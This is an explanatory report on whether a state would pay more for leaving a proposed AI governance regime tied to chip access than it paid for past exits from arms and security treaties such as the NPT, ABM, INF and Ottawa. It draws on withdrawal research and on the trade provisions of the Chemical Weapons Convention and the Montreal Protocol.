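# Whether leaving an AI governance regime would cost a state more than leaving past security treaties

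## What does it mean to leave a treaty, and what counts as a cost of leaving?

States sometimes leave treaties that limit dangerous technologies. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. In 2003 North Korea announced its exit from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). No comparable treaty yet limits the development of advanced artificial intelligence, but researchers have proposed several. Some of the proposals would tie membership to things a state needs in order to use AI at all, especially the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. A state that left such an agreement (an "AI regime") might lose much more than its reputation. It might also gain more, because it could build systems that the remaining members had given up. Whether leaving would cost more than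 leaving an arms treaty depends on both what the state would lose and what it would gain.

### How a state leaves

A state withdraws from a treaty, or denounces it, when it unilaterally ends its own membership. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a treaty among many states normally continues after one leaves, whereas a treaty between two states ends for both. The right to leave usually comes from a clause in the treaty. If the treaty has no such clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave on its own only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

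Most exit clauses do not require a state to give reasons for leaving. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Under the ABM Treaty, a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests", and it had to tell the other side what those events were. The NPT has nearly the same wording. Because the withdrawing state judges for itself whether the condition is met, the clause obliges it to explain its decision but does little to stop it from leaving. Other parties can still dispute the withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many NPT members do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and that some of them, including the United States, therefore regard it as a violator.

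A state that announces its withdrawal from a treaty must usually wait out a notice period before it is released. Helfer finds that twelve or six months is most common across treaties of all kinds. Security treaties often have shorter periods. The NPT sets three months, and Finke's survey gives three for the Biological Weapons Convention and for New START (the last US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear arms), six for its predecessor START, and twelve for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Every obligation continues until the period ends, and the state remains answerable afterwards for any earlier violations. It may also change its mind during the period, as North Korea did in 1993. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty has ended. Under an AI regime, the notice period would keep a departing state bound by its obligations,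 but it would also let the state keep a member's right to buy chips until the period ended.

Exit in this sense is lawful, and it differs from three other ways a treaty can stop restraining a state. A violator breaks the rules while remaining a party. Russian President Boris Yeltsin, for example, admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which his country had never left. A state that suspends its participation stops performing some or all of its duties but remains a member, as Russia did with New START in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. A treaty can also expire without anyone deciding to end it, as New START did in February 2026. These differences affect the cost, because a secret violator keeps the benefits of membership until others catch it, while a state that withdraws announces the date on which others may cut it off.

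Helfer reports a count of 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the 5,416 agreements in the pool (3.5 per cent) had lost even one member this way. States mostly join treaties they expect to be able to live with, and a state that does not want to leave provides no evidence about the cost of leaving, so the low figure does not prove that leaving is costly.

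### What exists for AI in late 2026

As of the end of November 2026, there is no binding agreement limiting AI development for a state to leave. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what a state may build.

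The United States and China are still at the stage of talking. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 on a line of communication about AI safety. Two months later, an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational, VOA (2026) reported. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Chinese version was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control. An understanding that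 one side describes in a television interview gives neither side a withdrawal clause to invoke. A stricter text does not look close either, because Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology at the same summit, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported.

States have also formed groupings, among them the US-led Pax Silica, which concerns supply chains, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, but neither caps AI development. The hard constraints are national export controls. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced AI chip China could buy, and only under licence. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A state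 subject to such controls cannot withdraw from them, because it never joined them.

### Two proposals as test cases

Any estimate of the cost of leaving an AI regime therefore has to rely on proposals. The most fully drafted comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers regard artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. Members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic done in training), about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1,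 released in January 2025. They would also monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and inspect every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025). Under Article I, only parties may have AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence. Article XII authorises sabotage, seizure and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone whom credible evidence shows to be working towards superintelligence. A party may lawfully withdraw under Article XV, but withdrawal would not protect it from these measures, because Article XII also covers non-parties.

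In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a milder arrangement called the Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether states apply them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Parties would then export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that had passed. Training the most advanced models would remain legal, under supervision. The export restriction would put pressure on states because new generations of chips arrive so quickly that a stockpile is soon out of date, and the critical suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state that left would lose its imports, as it would if it failed an inspection, but it could regain them by returning to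 compliance.

### The accounting

One formula serves for both arms treaties and AI regimes:

**net exit cost = R + P + qL − G**

R is relational cost, the loss of other states' willingness to make agreements with the one that left. P covers sanctions and other penalties, including the military action in MIRI's Article XII. L is the value of the benefits that members can withhold, counted only until the state replaces them from its own industry or another supplier. The factor q, between 0 and 1, is the share of that loss that suppliers impose. If half the trade continues because governments are reluctant to stop it or smugglers get around them, q is 0.5. G is what the state gains by being free of the agreement. The gross exit cost is R + P + qL, which excludes G.

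The numbers in the following table are invented only to show how the formula behaves. They could stand for billions of dollars over ten years.

| Case (invented figures) | R | P | L | q | Gross cost | G | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms treaty with no supplies attached | 10 | 5 | 0 | – | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| AI regime, loose enforcement | 10 | 15 | 100 | 0.6 | 85 | 100 | −15 |
| AI regime, tight enforcement | 10 | 15 | 100 | 0.9 | 115 | 100 | 15 |
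| AI regime, loose enforcement, most chips already unavailable | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0.6 | 37 | 100 | −63 |

With loose enforcement, leaving the AI regime costs the state more than five times as much as leaving the arms treaty before gains are counted, but the gains from leaving exceed that cost. The state breaks even when q reaches 0.75, and its net cost is higher than for the arms treaty only when q exceeds 0.82. An AI regime can therefore have a much higher gross cost of leaving than an arms treaty and still have a lower net cost.

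The table simplifies by holding G at 100 throughout. Freedom to train enormous models is worth little to a state that cannot get the chips, so G should be the gain available with the computing capacity the state would actually have after leaving, and G will tend to fall as q rises. R and G are also hard to express in money, and any figure for either is partly a judgement.

L and G also differ between the two proposals. A member of the MIRI coalition has already given up training at the frontier, so by leaving it would mainly lose the hardware for running existing models and for the smaller projects the agreement allows. A state leaving Belfield's agreement would lose its place at the frontier, which is a much bigger L, and would escape only supervision, which suggests a smaller G. On this reckoning, the stricter agreement is the more tempting one to leave, unless the threat of force under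 Article XII offsets the difference.

### Why the baseline matters

L is the difference between what a state has as a member and what it would have after leaving. A state that cannot buy advanced chips as a member therefore loses no access to them by leaving.

If the United States kept its present export controls alongside a new agreement, China would risk losing its licensed purchases of H200s by leaving, and Bessent says Chinese firms are ordering few of those anyway. China would have more to lose if joining led to looser controls. Belfield defends the Secure Chips Agreement on the ground that existing controls cut China off, while the agreement would offer it looser restrictions in return for assurances that others can verify. Leaving would deprive China of something substantial only after those restrictions had been loosened somewhat, so the regime would have to supply a rival before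 gaining leverage over it. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely, though.

The other half of the comparison, the world after exit, can also change depending on which state leaves. When a minor member leaves, the agreement survives and the remaining members can withhold benefits from that state. If the United States or China left the MIRI coalition, the coalition might collapse and be unable to withhold anything, and the state that left would face a rival freed from the same limits. That state would then have to weigh what it gains from its own freedom against the effects of its rival's freedom.

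### Two expectations

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions available if needed. By the same reasoning, leaving should look unattractive, because a state that left would lose the supply of chips that members use to run today's AI models. It would also risk having its data centres disabled if it kept trying to build superintelligence. This argument assumes that governments already fear superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

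Some researchers envisage hardware that would let signatories shut down each other's AI infrastructure by withholding a digital key. Finke hopes for something like this but makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it does not exist. Material factors would then do little to bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to avoid the damage a violation would do to their reputations. In the formula, P and qL would be small, and R would have to outweigh G almost alone. Finke doubts that it would, because reputation matters most when states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, and it is uncertain whether they would. Finke's R also applies to violating a treaty. A state that gives notice, waits out the notice period and then leaves has broken no promise, so its R is probably lower.

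These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different states. The threat of losing chips matters much more to a country that buys them abroad than to the United States, whose firms design most of them.

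## What have states paid for leaving security treaties?

Governments that leave arms treaties have often alarmed their neighbours in other ways at about the same time, such as by testing a weapon or starting a war. Other states respond to all of it together, so the exit may explain only part of the punishment. The loss caused by leaving is the difference between what the state lost and what it would have lost had it stayed in the treaty and otherwise behaved the same way. Nobody can observe the second amount, but the order of events and the treatment of similar states give some idea of it.

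### North Korea, 2003

North Korea is the usual example of a state that suffered for leaving. It joined the NPT in 1985 and first gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. That notice led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme. In return, a US-led consortium agreed to build it two power reactors and to deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime.

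The bargain collapsed before North Korea left. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium decided in November to stop the oil, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal, blaming American hostility. It claimed that one day's notice was enough, because it had suspended its 1993 notice with a day left to run. Oil deliveries had stopped while North Korea was still a member, so the lost oil is not an exit cost.

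North Korea suffered very little for the exit itself. The IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in February 2003 for breaching its safeguards obligations, and the Council expressed concern in April but took no action. The consortium suspended work on the reactors at the end of the year and later cancelled them, although the dispute over enrichment had probably already ended any chance of completing them. In August 2003 China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States began joint talks with North Korea. By September 2005 they were discussing energy aid again, and North Korea had promised to return to the NPT at an early date, which it never did.

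The UN sanctions came after North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which barred trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes. The Council tightened the sanctions after more tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned North Korean coal exports and limited imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year.

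North Korea's nuclear tests probably brought the sanctions, and its exit from the NPT made them easier to agree on. The Security Council did not need a withdrawal before it would punish a nuclear programme, since Iran was still an NPT member when the Council first imposed sanctions on it in December 2006. But having once accepted the NPT's obligations may have counted against North Korea. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, and when they tested weapons in 1998 the Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. Resolution 1718 also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) gives isolation as the consequence of that withdrawal, but it was written before the first test, when North Korea had already been isolated for decades and the heaviest sanctions had yet to come.

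A government that wants to leave a treaty to build a weapon the treaty forbids will reasonably consider the consequences of leaving and of building together. They still need to be counted separately, because a state could be sanctioned for building the weapon without leaving the treaty, and a state that left but built nothing would avoid those sanctions.

### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has suffered sanctions and air strikes without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA first reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions. The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, but they returned in 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. It has since let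 inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but none of the bombed ones. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China opposed the resolution, and either can veto action in the Council.

Iranian legislators have been pressing for withdrawal from the NPT. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported one bill on 20 September, and UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, relaying Al Jazeera, counted ten registered proposals. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chair of parliament's national security commission, said that parliament would urgently pass a law as soon as the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to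 expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei told reporters that the state has not decided to leave and that Iran keeps its obligations for as long as it is a party, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*. The IAEA's board evidently disagrees that Iran is keeping them. But Iran has not given the three months' notice, and at the end of November 2026 it is still a member.

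Iran can no longer avoid sanctions or air strikes by staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it left, it might still lose Russian and Chinese support in the Security Council or provoke another attack. It would also lose the ability to threaten to leave, which has some bargaining value, since Iranian officials are offering to resume inspections as part of a wider agreement. In general, the more a state has already been punished for its other conduct, the less additional punishment it faces for leaving.

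### Three American exits

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, arguing that it prevented his country from defending itself against missiles held by terrorists or hostile smaller states. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia still signed another arms treaty with the United States in May 2002, less than six months after Bush's announcement and three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. The new treaty limited each side's deployed strategic warheads.

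Russia did respond in the military field. The day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. START II had never entered into force, so the immediate loss was small. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider, as Russia's answer to American missile defence and the end of the ABM Treaty. But he had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russian engineers had worked on hypersonic gliders since Soviet times. Some of that arsenal may be a result of the American withdrawal, but after sixteen years nobody can say how much.

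The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States, which had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, gave notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. The NATO allies supported the decision and blamed Russia for the treaty's end. A state that leaves a treaty over an alleged breach can therefore avoid most of the damage to its relations with partners who believe the allegation.

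Both sides could then build the missiles the treaty had banned. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after leaving. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and in August 2025 it ended its self-declared moratorium on deploying such missiles. European allies are more exposed to these missiles than the United States is. If the American accusation was right, however, Russia was already deploying banned missiles while the treaty was in force, so the exit removed a restraint that had partly failed.

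The Treaty on Open Skies allows its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the images. The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave, saying that Russia had unlawfully restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and it left on 22 November. The allies were less supportive this time. A group of European governments, including France and Germany, shared the complaint about Russia but publicly regretted the exit and stayed in the treaty.

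Members of the Open Skies Treaty could withhold its benefits from a state that left. The United States lost its flights over Russia and its right to the other members' images, but it has its own observation satellites and could easily bear the loss. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images to Washington, and left in December 2021 after failing to get that guarantee. The European members then lost their flights over Russia too, so the American exit also harmed states that had opposed it.

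### Russia and the CFE Treaty

Russia spent sixteen years leaving the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which had limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals since the early 1990s. In December 2007 it suspended its participation, objecting to NATO's enlargement and to the failure of NATO members to ratify a revised version. NATO members had refused to ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia the military data that the treaty required. Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, saying that NATO's expansion had made the treaty obsolete.

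NATO condemned the withdrawal, and its members in the treaty announced that they would suspend it too. Russia was by then under extensive Western sanctions, but governments had imposed those for its invasion of Ukraine. The formal exit did Russia almost no further harm. The treaty had long since stopped restraining either side in any way that mattered to the war, and Russia had already lost the other side's data after suspending its participation in 2007. The allies withheld that data because Russia had stopped carrying out the treaty, and they took four years to do so. If Russia had left outright in 2007, the same loss would have looked like a penalty for leaving.

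### The Ottawa Convention, 2025–26

The states that left security treaties most recently have good reputations. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention, and they argued that Russia had become too serious a threat for them to give up a weapon it uses freely.

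The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross criticised the departures. Norway, which also borders Russia, regretted Finland's decision and stayed in. No government imposed sanctions on the five, and their alliances did not visibly suffer. Their exit gave Russia no new freedom, because the convention had never bound it. If the five lay mines, the most likely victims are civilians who later step on them.

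The convention also has an unusual exit clause, under which withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the leaving state is then at war. If it is, it must wait until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not provide for. The clause gives a state that fears war a reason to leave early, and the five neighbours left while they were still at peace.

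The table lists the losses that plausibly followed from each exit. The military column covers both attacks on the state that left and the weapons or freedom of action that its rivals gained.

| Exit | Relational cost | Material cost | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | Slight at first; five states opened talks within eight months | Two unfinished reactors, probably lost anyway; some share of the sanctions after the 2006 test | None clearly due to exit |
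| United States, ABM, 2002 | Slight; new treaty with Russia before exit took effect | None | End of START II; later Russian weapons, link uncertain |
| United States, INF, 2019 | Slight; NATO support | None | Russia free to deploy openly; European allies more exposed |
| United States, Open Skies, 2020 | Public regret from European allies | Flights over Russia and shared images | Slight for the United States; allies lost flights when Russia left |
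| Russia, CFE, 2023 | Condemnation by NATO | None; sanctions were for the invasion of Ukraine | NATO members suspended their own limits |
| Five states, Ottawa, 2025–26 | Criticism from the UN, the Red Cross and Norway | None | None from Russia, which never joined |

### How many later agreements a leaver loses

Diplomatic cases show open anger more clearly than agreements that quietly never happen. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt tried to count these missing agreements. He used the UN's public registry, which records 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and 1,430 withdrawals. Schmidt excluded the many withdrawals that were coordinated, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it in 1991. That left 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left and the others remained bound. He concentrated on the 222 that were the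 first from their treaty, because an exit can prompt others, and members who expect a second exit may change their behaviour in advance.

Schmidt measured cooperation by what he calls "joins", the number of treaties that a state ratifies in a given year to which the leaver already belongs. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's joins with the United States that year were four. He then compared fellow members of the abandoned treaty with states outside it, a method known as difference-in-differences:

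**effect of exit = (members' joins after − before) − (non-members' joins after − before)**

Subtracting the non-members' change removes anything that affected everybody, such as a general slump in treaty-making. In Schmidt's small example, the average falls from 1.5 joins to 0.5 among fellow members and from 1 to 0.5 among non-members. Half of the members' decline therefore had nothing to do with the exit, which leaves an estimated effect of −0.5.

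This works only if both groups would have followed parallel paths without the exit. Schmidt therefore matched each fellow member with up to five non-members that had resembled it over the previous four years on measures including trade and treaty ties with the leaver, power and level of democracy. He also repeated the calculation as though each exit had happened two years earlier and found no significant drop, which suggests that relations were not already deteriorating before the state announced its exit.

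Over the seven years beginning with the exit, fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state than the comparison group did. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and reached 9.8 per cent after four. Non-members did not noticeably change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that withdrawal damages particular relationships rather than the departing state's general reputation.

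A 7.9 per cent drop amounts to few treaties. The average treaty in the data has about 25 members, each of which had joined the leaver in 2.1 agreements in the year before the exit. At that rate they would deposit 368 ratifications over seven years. After an exit they deposit about 339, or 29 fewer, which is little more than one per member. Schmidt regards this as a meaningful loss, since states often get their way by assembling coalitions. But he counts a minor customs convention the same as a defence pact, so his figures don't measure how much the missing agreements would have been worth.

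Exits from every kind of treaty reduced later cooperation on similar matters. Leaving security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment. Leaving human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on security and economic cooperation, and that decline may have begun before the exit. Schmidt attributes the difference to the direct harm that leaving a security or economic treaty does to the remaining members, which gives them more reason to retaliate.

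For arms treaties, though, the evidence for this is very thin. Of the 222 exits, 121 were from economic treaties and only nine from security treaties. Schmidt analysed the two kinds together, so his spillover result is in effect about economic treaties. His security category is also broad, covering narcotics and policing as well as disarmament. And because he covers only multilateral treaties up to 2010, his data include none of the American or Russian exits described above.

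The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. When Schmidt ran a more conventional regression, the drop was between 2.0 and 3.4 per cent. He prefers his other method, which gave a larger figure, because the conventional one is biased when the same states experience several exits. His estimates are probably still too low for a bitter political dispute, because the registry includes many exits that nobody minded and leaves out states that simply stopped complying. Only two of the 222 exits broke the treaty's own rules on withdrawal. The drop was larger when the leaver was a major power and when the treaty had at least twenty members, and both conditions would be likely in an important AI regime.

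There were few security exits to count, so Schmidt examined one closely. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced France's withdrawal from NATO's status of forces agreement and said American troops must leave the country. President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials still demanded greater concessions from France in later negotiations. NATO members' treaty ratifications with France fell relative to those of non-members, stayed low until de Gaulle died in 1970, and returned to their old level by 1972. That recovery may be unusual, because across the whole dataset a change of leader in the state that had left made little difference.

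### Leaving international organizations

There is more evidence on leaving international organizations than on leaving security treaties. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, by the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2026), counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the states that left later came back. They report that governments carry out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and they interpret withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move by a dissatisfied member. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, twice and returned twice, and its third departure takes effect at the end of December 2026.

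*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), by the same two researchers, finds that after a state leaves an international organization, assessments of its political risk worsen and investors lose confidence in it. Other states become less likely to sign treaties with it, and its chance of winning an elected seat on the Security Council falls. The researchers tested for material losses in economic organizations and found that they were limited. They had expected this because governments choose when to leave, can find substitutes for what they give up and may gain something by leaving.

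*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a state after it leaves an organization. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's result, because those firms belong to no treaty. The two findings could both be right if investors treat an exit as evidence of how a government behaves, while governments outside the treaty see no reason to turn down their next agreement with it. Relational cost would then extend further than Schmidt's data on ratifications show, but the additional cost would matter mostly to states that need foreign capital.

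Organizations differ from arms treaties, however. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only formal bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the ABM and INF treaties. A state that leaves a cultural or trade body loses votes and services, but its former partners seldom feel less safe, and it can usually return by resuming its dues. No state in the table has returned to the treaty it left. By the time a later government wants to return, the other side may have built the weapons the treaty restricted or left as well.

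In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bree Bang-Jensen identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019 and found that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. That rarity alone does not show that leaving a security agreement harms the state that leaves. The states that withdrew from treaties most often include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all heavily committed to international cooperation, so routine exits evidently do not ruin a state's standing.

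### The size of the baseline

Leaving a security treaty has cost little for a powerful state, or for one whose allies sympathise with its reasons. The relational cost, R in the formula, is between 2 and 10 per cent fewer shared treaties with fellow members over several years, if security exits resemble the mostly economic ones Schmidt studied. Other states did not impose sanctions for a lawful exit alone in any of the six cases, though North Korea is a doubtful case, so P is close to zero. Apart from the Open Skies images, the treaties supplied little that the remaining members could withhold. The NPT's conditions on nuclear supply are a partial exception, but North Korea had lost most of its outside help before it left.

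A rival's military response may harm the leaving state the most, and its effect is the hardest to estimate. A rival's new missiles reduce what the leaver gains from its own freedom, so they lower G in the formula. The new weapons that followed the American exits may have reduced American security seriously or hardly at all, depending on what Russia would have built anyway.

An AI regime would not have to withhold much to exceed this baseline in gross terms. But the baseline covers only states that chose to leave, presumably because they expected the consequences to be mild. An average member would therefore probably lose more by leaving than these cases suggest. The cases are a better guide for a state that is seriously considering departure, which is the kind an AI regime would most need to deter.

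## Which treaties have used trade or supply to make leaving expensive?

A few treaties control goods that their members need. The closest precedents for an AI regime tied to chips are those covering chemicals, ozone-depleting gases and civil nuclear supplies. Their drafters mostly wanted to bring in reluctant states or keep dangerous materials from outsiders, but the same controls would apply to a state that left, because it would become an outsider.

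### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules for trade with non-members. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Rautenbach and Kumar, sets out these rules on behalf of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no other use. Members may transfer them only to one another, in small quantities and for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol for dyeing textiles. For the first three years, members could sell these to a non-member that certified how it would use them, but since 29 April 2000 they may not trade them with non-members. Schedule 3 covers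 chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene for plastics, and members may still sell these to non-members with a certificate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions are tightest where the least commerce is at stake. By April 1997 enough states had ratified the treaty to bring it into force, but the US Senate was still deciding. At a Senate hearing that month on the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Commerce Under Secretary William Reinsch warned that America's allies would have to impose controls on American firms if the United States stayed out. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the same hearing that the industry exported more than $60 billion a year. His association estimated that $600 million of annual sales were at risk, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports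 CWC*. That is about 1 per cent of exports, and the estimate is unlikely to be too low because both the association and the White House were campaigning for ratification. Even the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which attacked the treaty, accepted that the association's members would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

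Even so small a loss could influence the United States, because it gave up very little by joining. Congress had voted in 1985 to end production of chemical weapons and start destroying the stockpile, so G in the formula was close to zero. The loss would also have fallen on large exporters who knew how to lobby. Kevin Kearns, who represented mostly family-owned manufacturers, opposed the treaty at the hearing, saying that an inspection could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000. If the United States considered withdrawing, the large exporters would have the same reason to object as they had in 1997.

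States that may have wanted chemical weapons responded differently. Egypt and North Korea never joined, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Syria stayed out until 2013, when it joined under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Syria then used chemical weapons, failed to comply with OPCW inspections, and lost some of its rights under the treaty. Syria did not withdraw. A ban on trade with non-parties gives a government that wants the forbidden weapon a reason to stay in the treaty and cheat.

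Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting universal membership but name no state that joined because of them. Governments have also exempted friendly non-parties from trade restrictions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) describes an American rule, stricter than the convention, that required a licence to export to non-parties the technology for making four chemicals, but exempted Israel and Taiwan.

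### Ozone and the tipping point

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that damage the ozone layer. It is an environmental treaty, but its trade ban has the clearest design of the three. The amended text in UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the first group of controlled gases from non-parties from 1 January 1990. In 1993 members also stopped exporting these gases to non-parties, and most stopped importing non-parties' products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

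*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) says that bans of this kind are meant to encourage states to join and to prevent non-parties from enjoying the environmental gains without making similar efforts. In his work on trade and the Montreal Protocol, Duncan Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the ban's main purpose. Some had wanted as many members as possible. Others had wanted to stop CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty, and saw wider membership as a side effect. The ban did not apply to non-parties that kept to the protocol's limits and submitted data to show it, so a state's access to trade depended on its conduct as well as its membership.

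The economist Scott Barrett, whose *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) analyses the protocol at length, argues that a trade ban of this kind sustains membership only once enough states have joined. Suppose that 100 identical countries trade with one another, and that each trading partner is worth 1 unit a year. Complying with the treaty costs a country 30 units a year, after counting the benefit it receives from its own cuts. Members refuse all trade with non-members. If n of the other 99 countries are members, then:

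**value of being inside = n − 30**

**value of being outside = 99 − n**

| Other members (n) | Value inside | Value outside | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 59 | Gain of 49 |
| 64 | 34 | 35 | Gain of 1 |
| 65 | 35 | 34 | Loss of 1 |
| 80 | 50 | 19 | Loss of 31 |
| 99 | 69 | 0 | Loss of 69 |

The tipping point lies between 64 and 65. Below it, every member would do better to leave and the treaty collapses, while above it every non-member would do better to join, until all 100 countries are members. Without the trade ban, a country would keep all 99 trading partners whether it joined or not, so it would always save 30 by leaving.

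A ban on trade with non-members can help a treaty only after enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven states, with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled gases, had ratified it. Members must also be willing to enforce the ban, which is expensive while many of their trading partners remain outside. The Protocol's members had a selfish reason to enforce theirs, because if they had kept buying CFCs from non-members, their own producers would have lost business to factories abroad and the ozone layer would have been no better protected.

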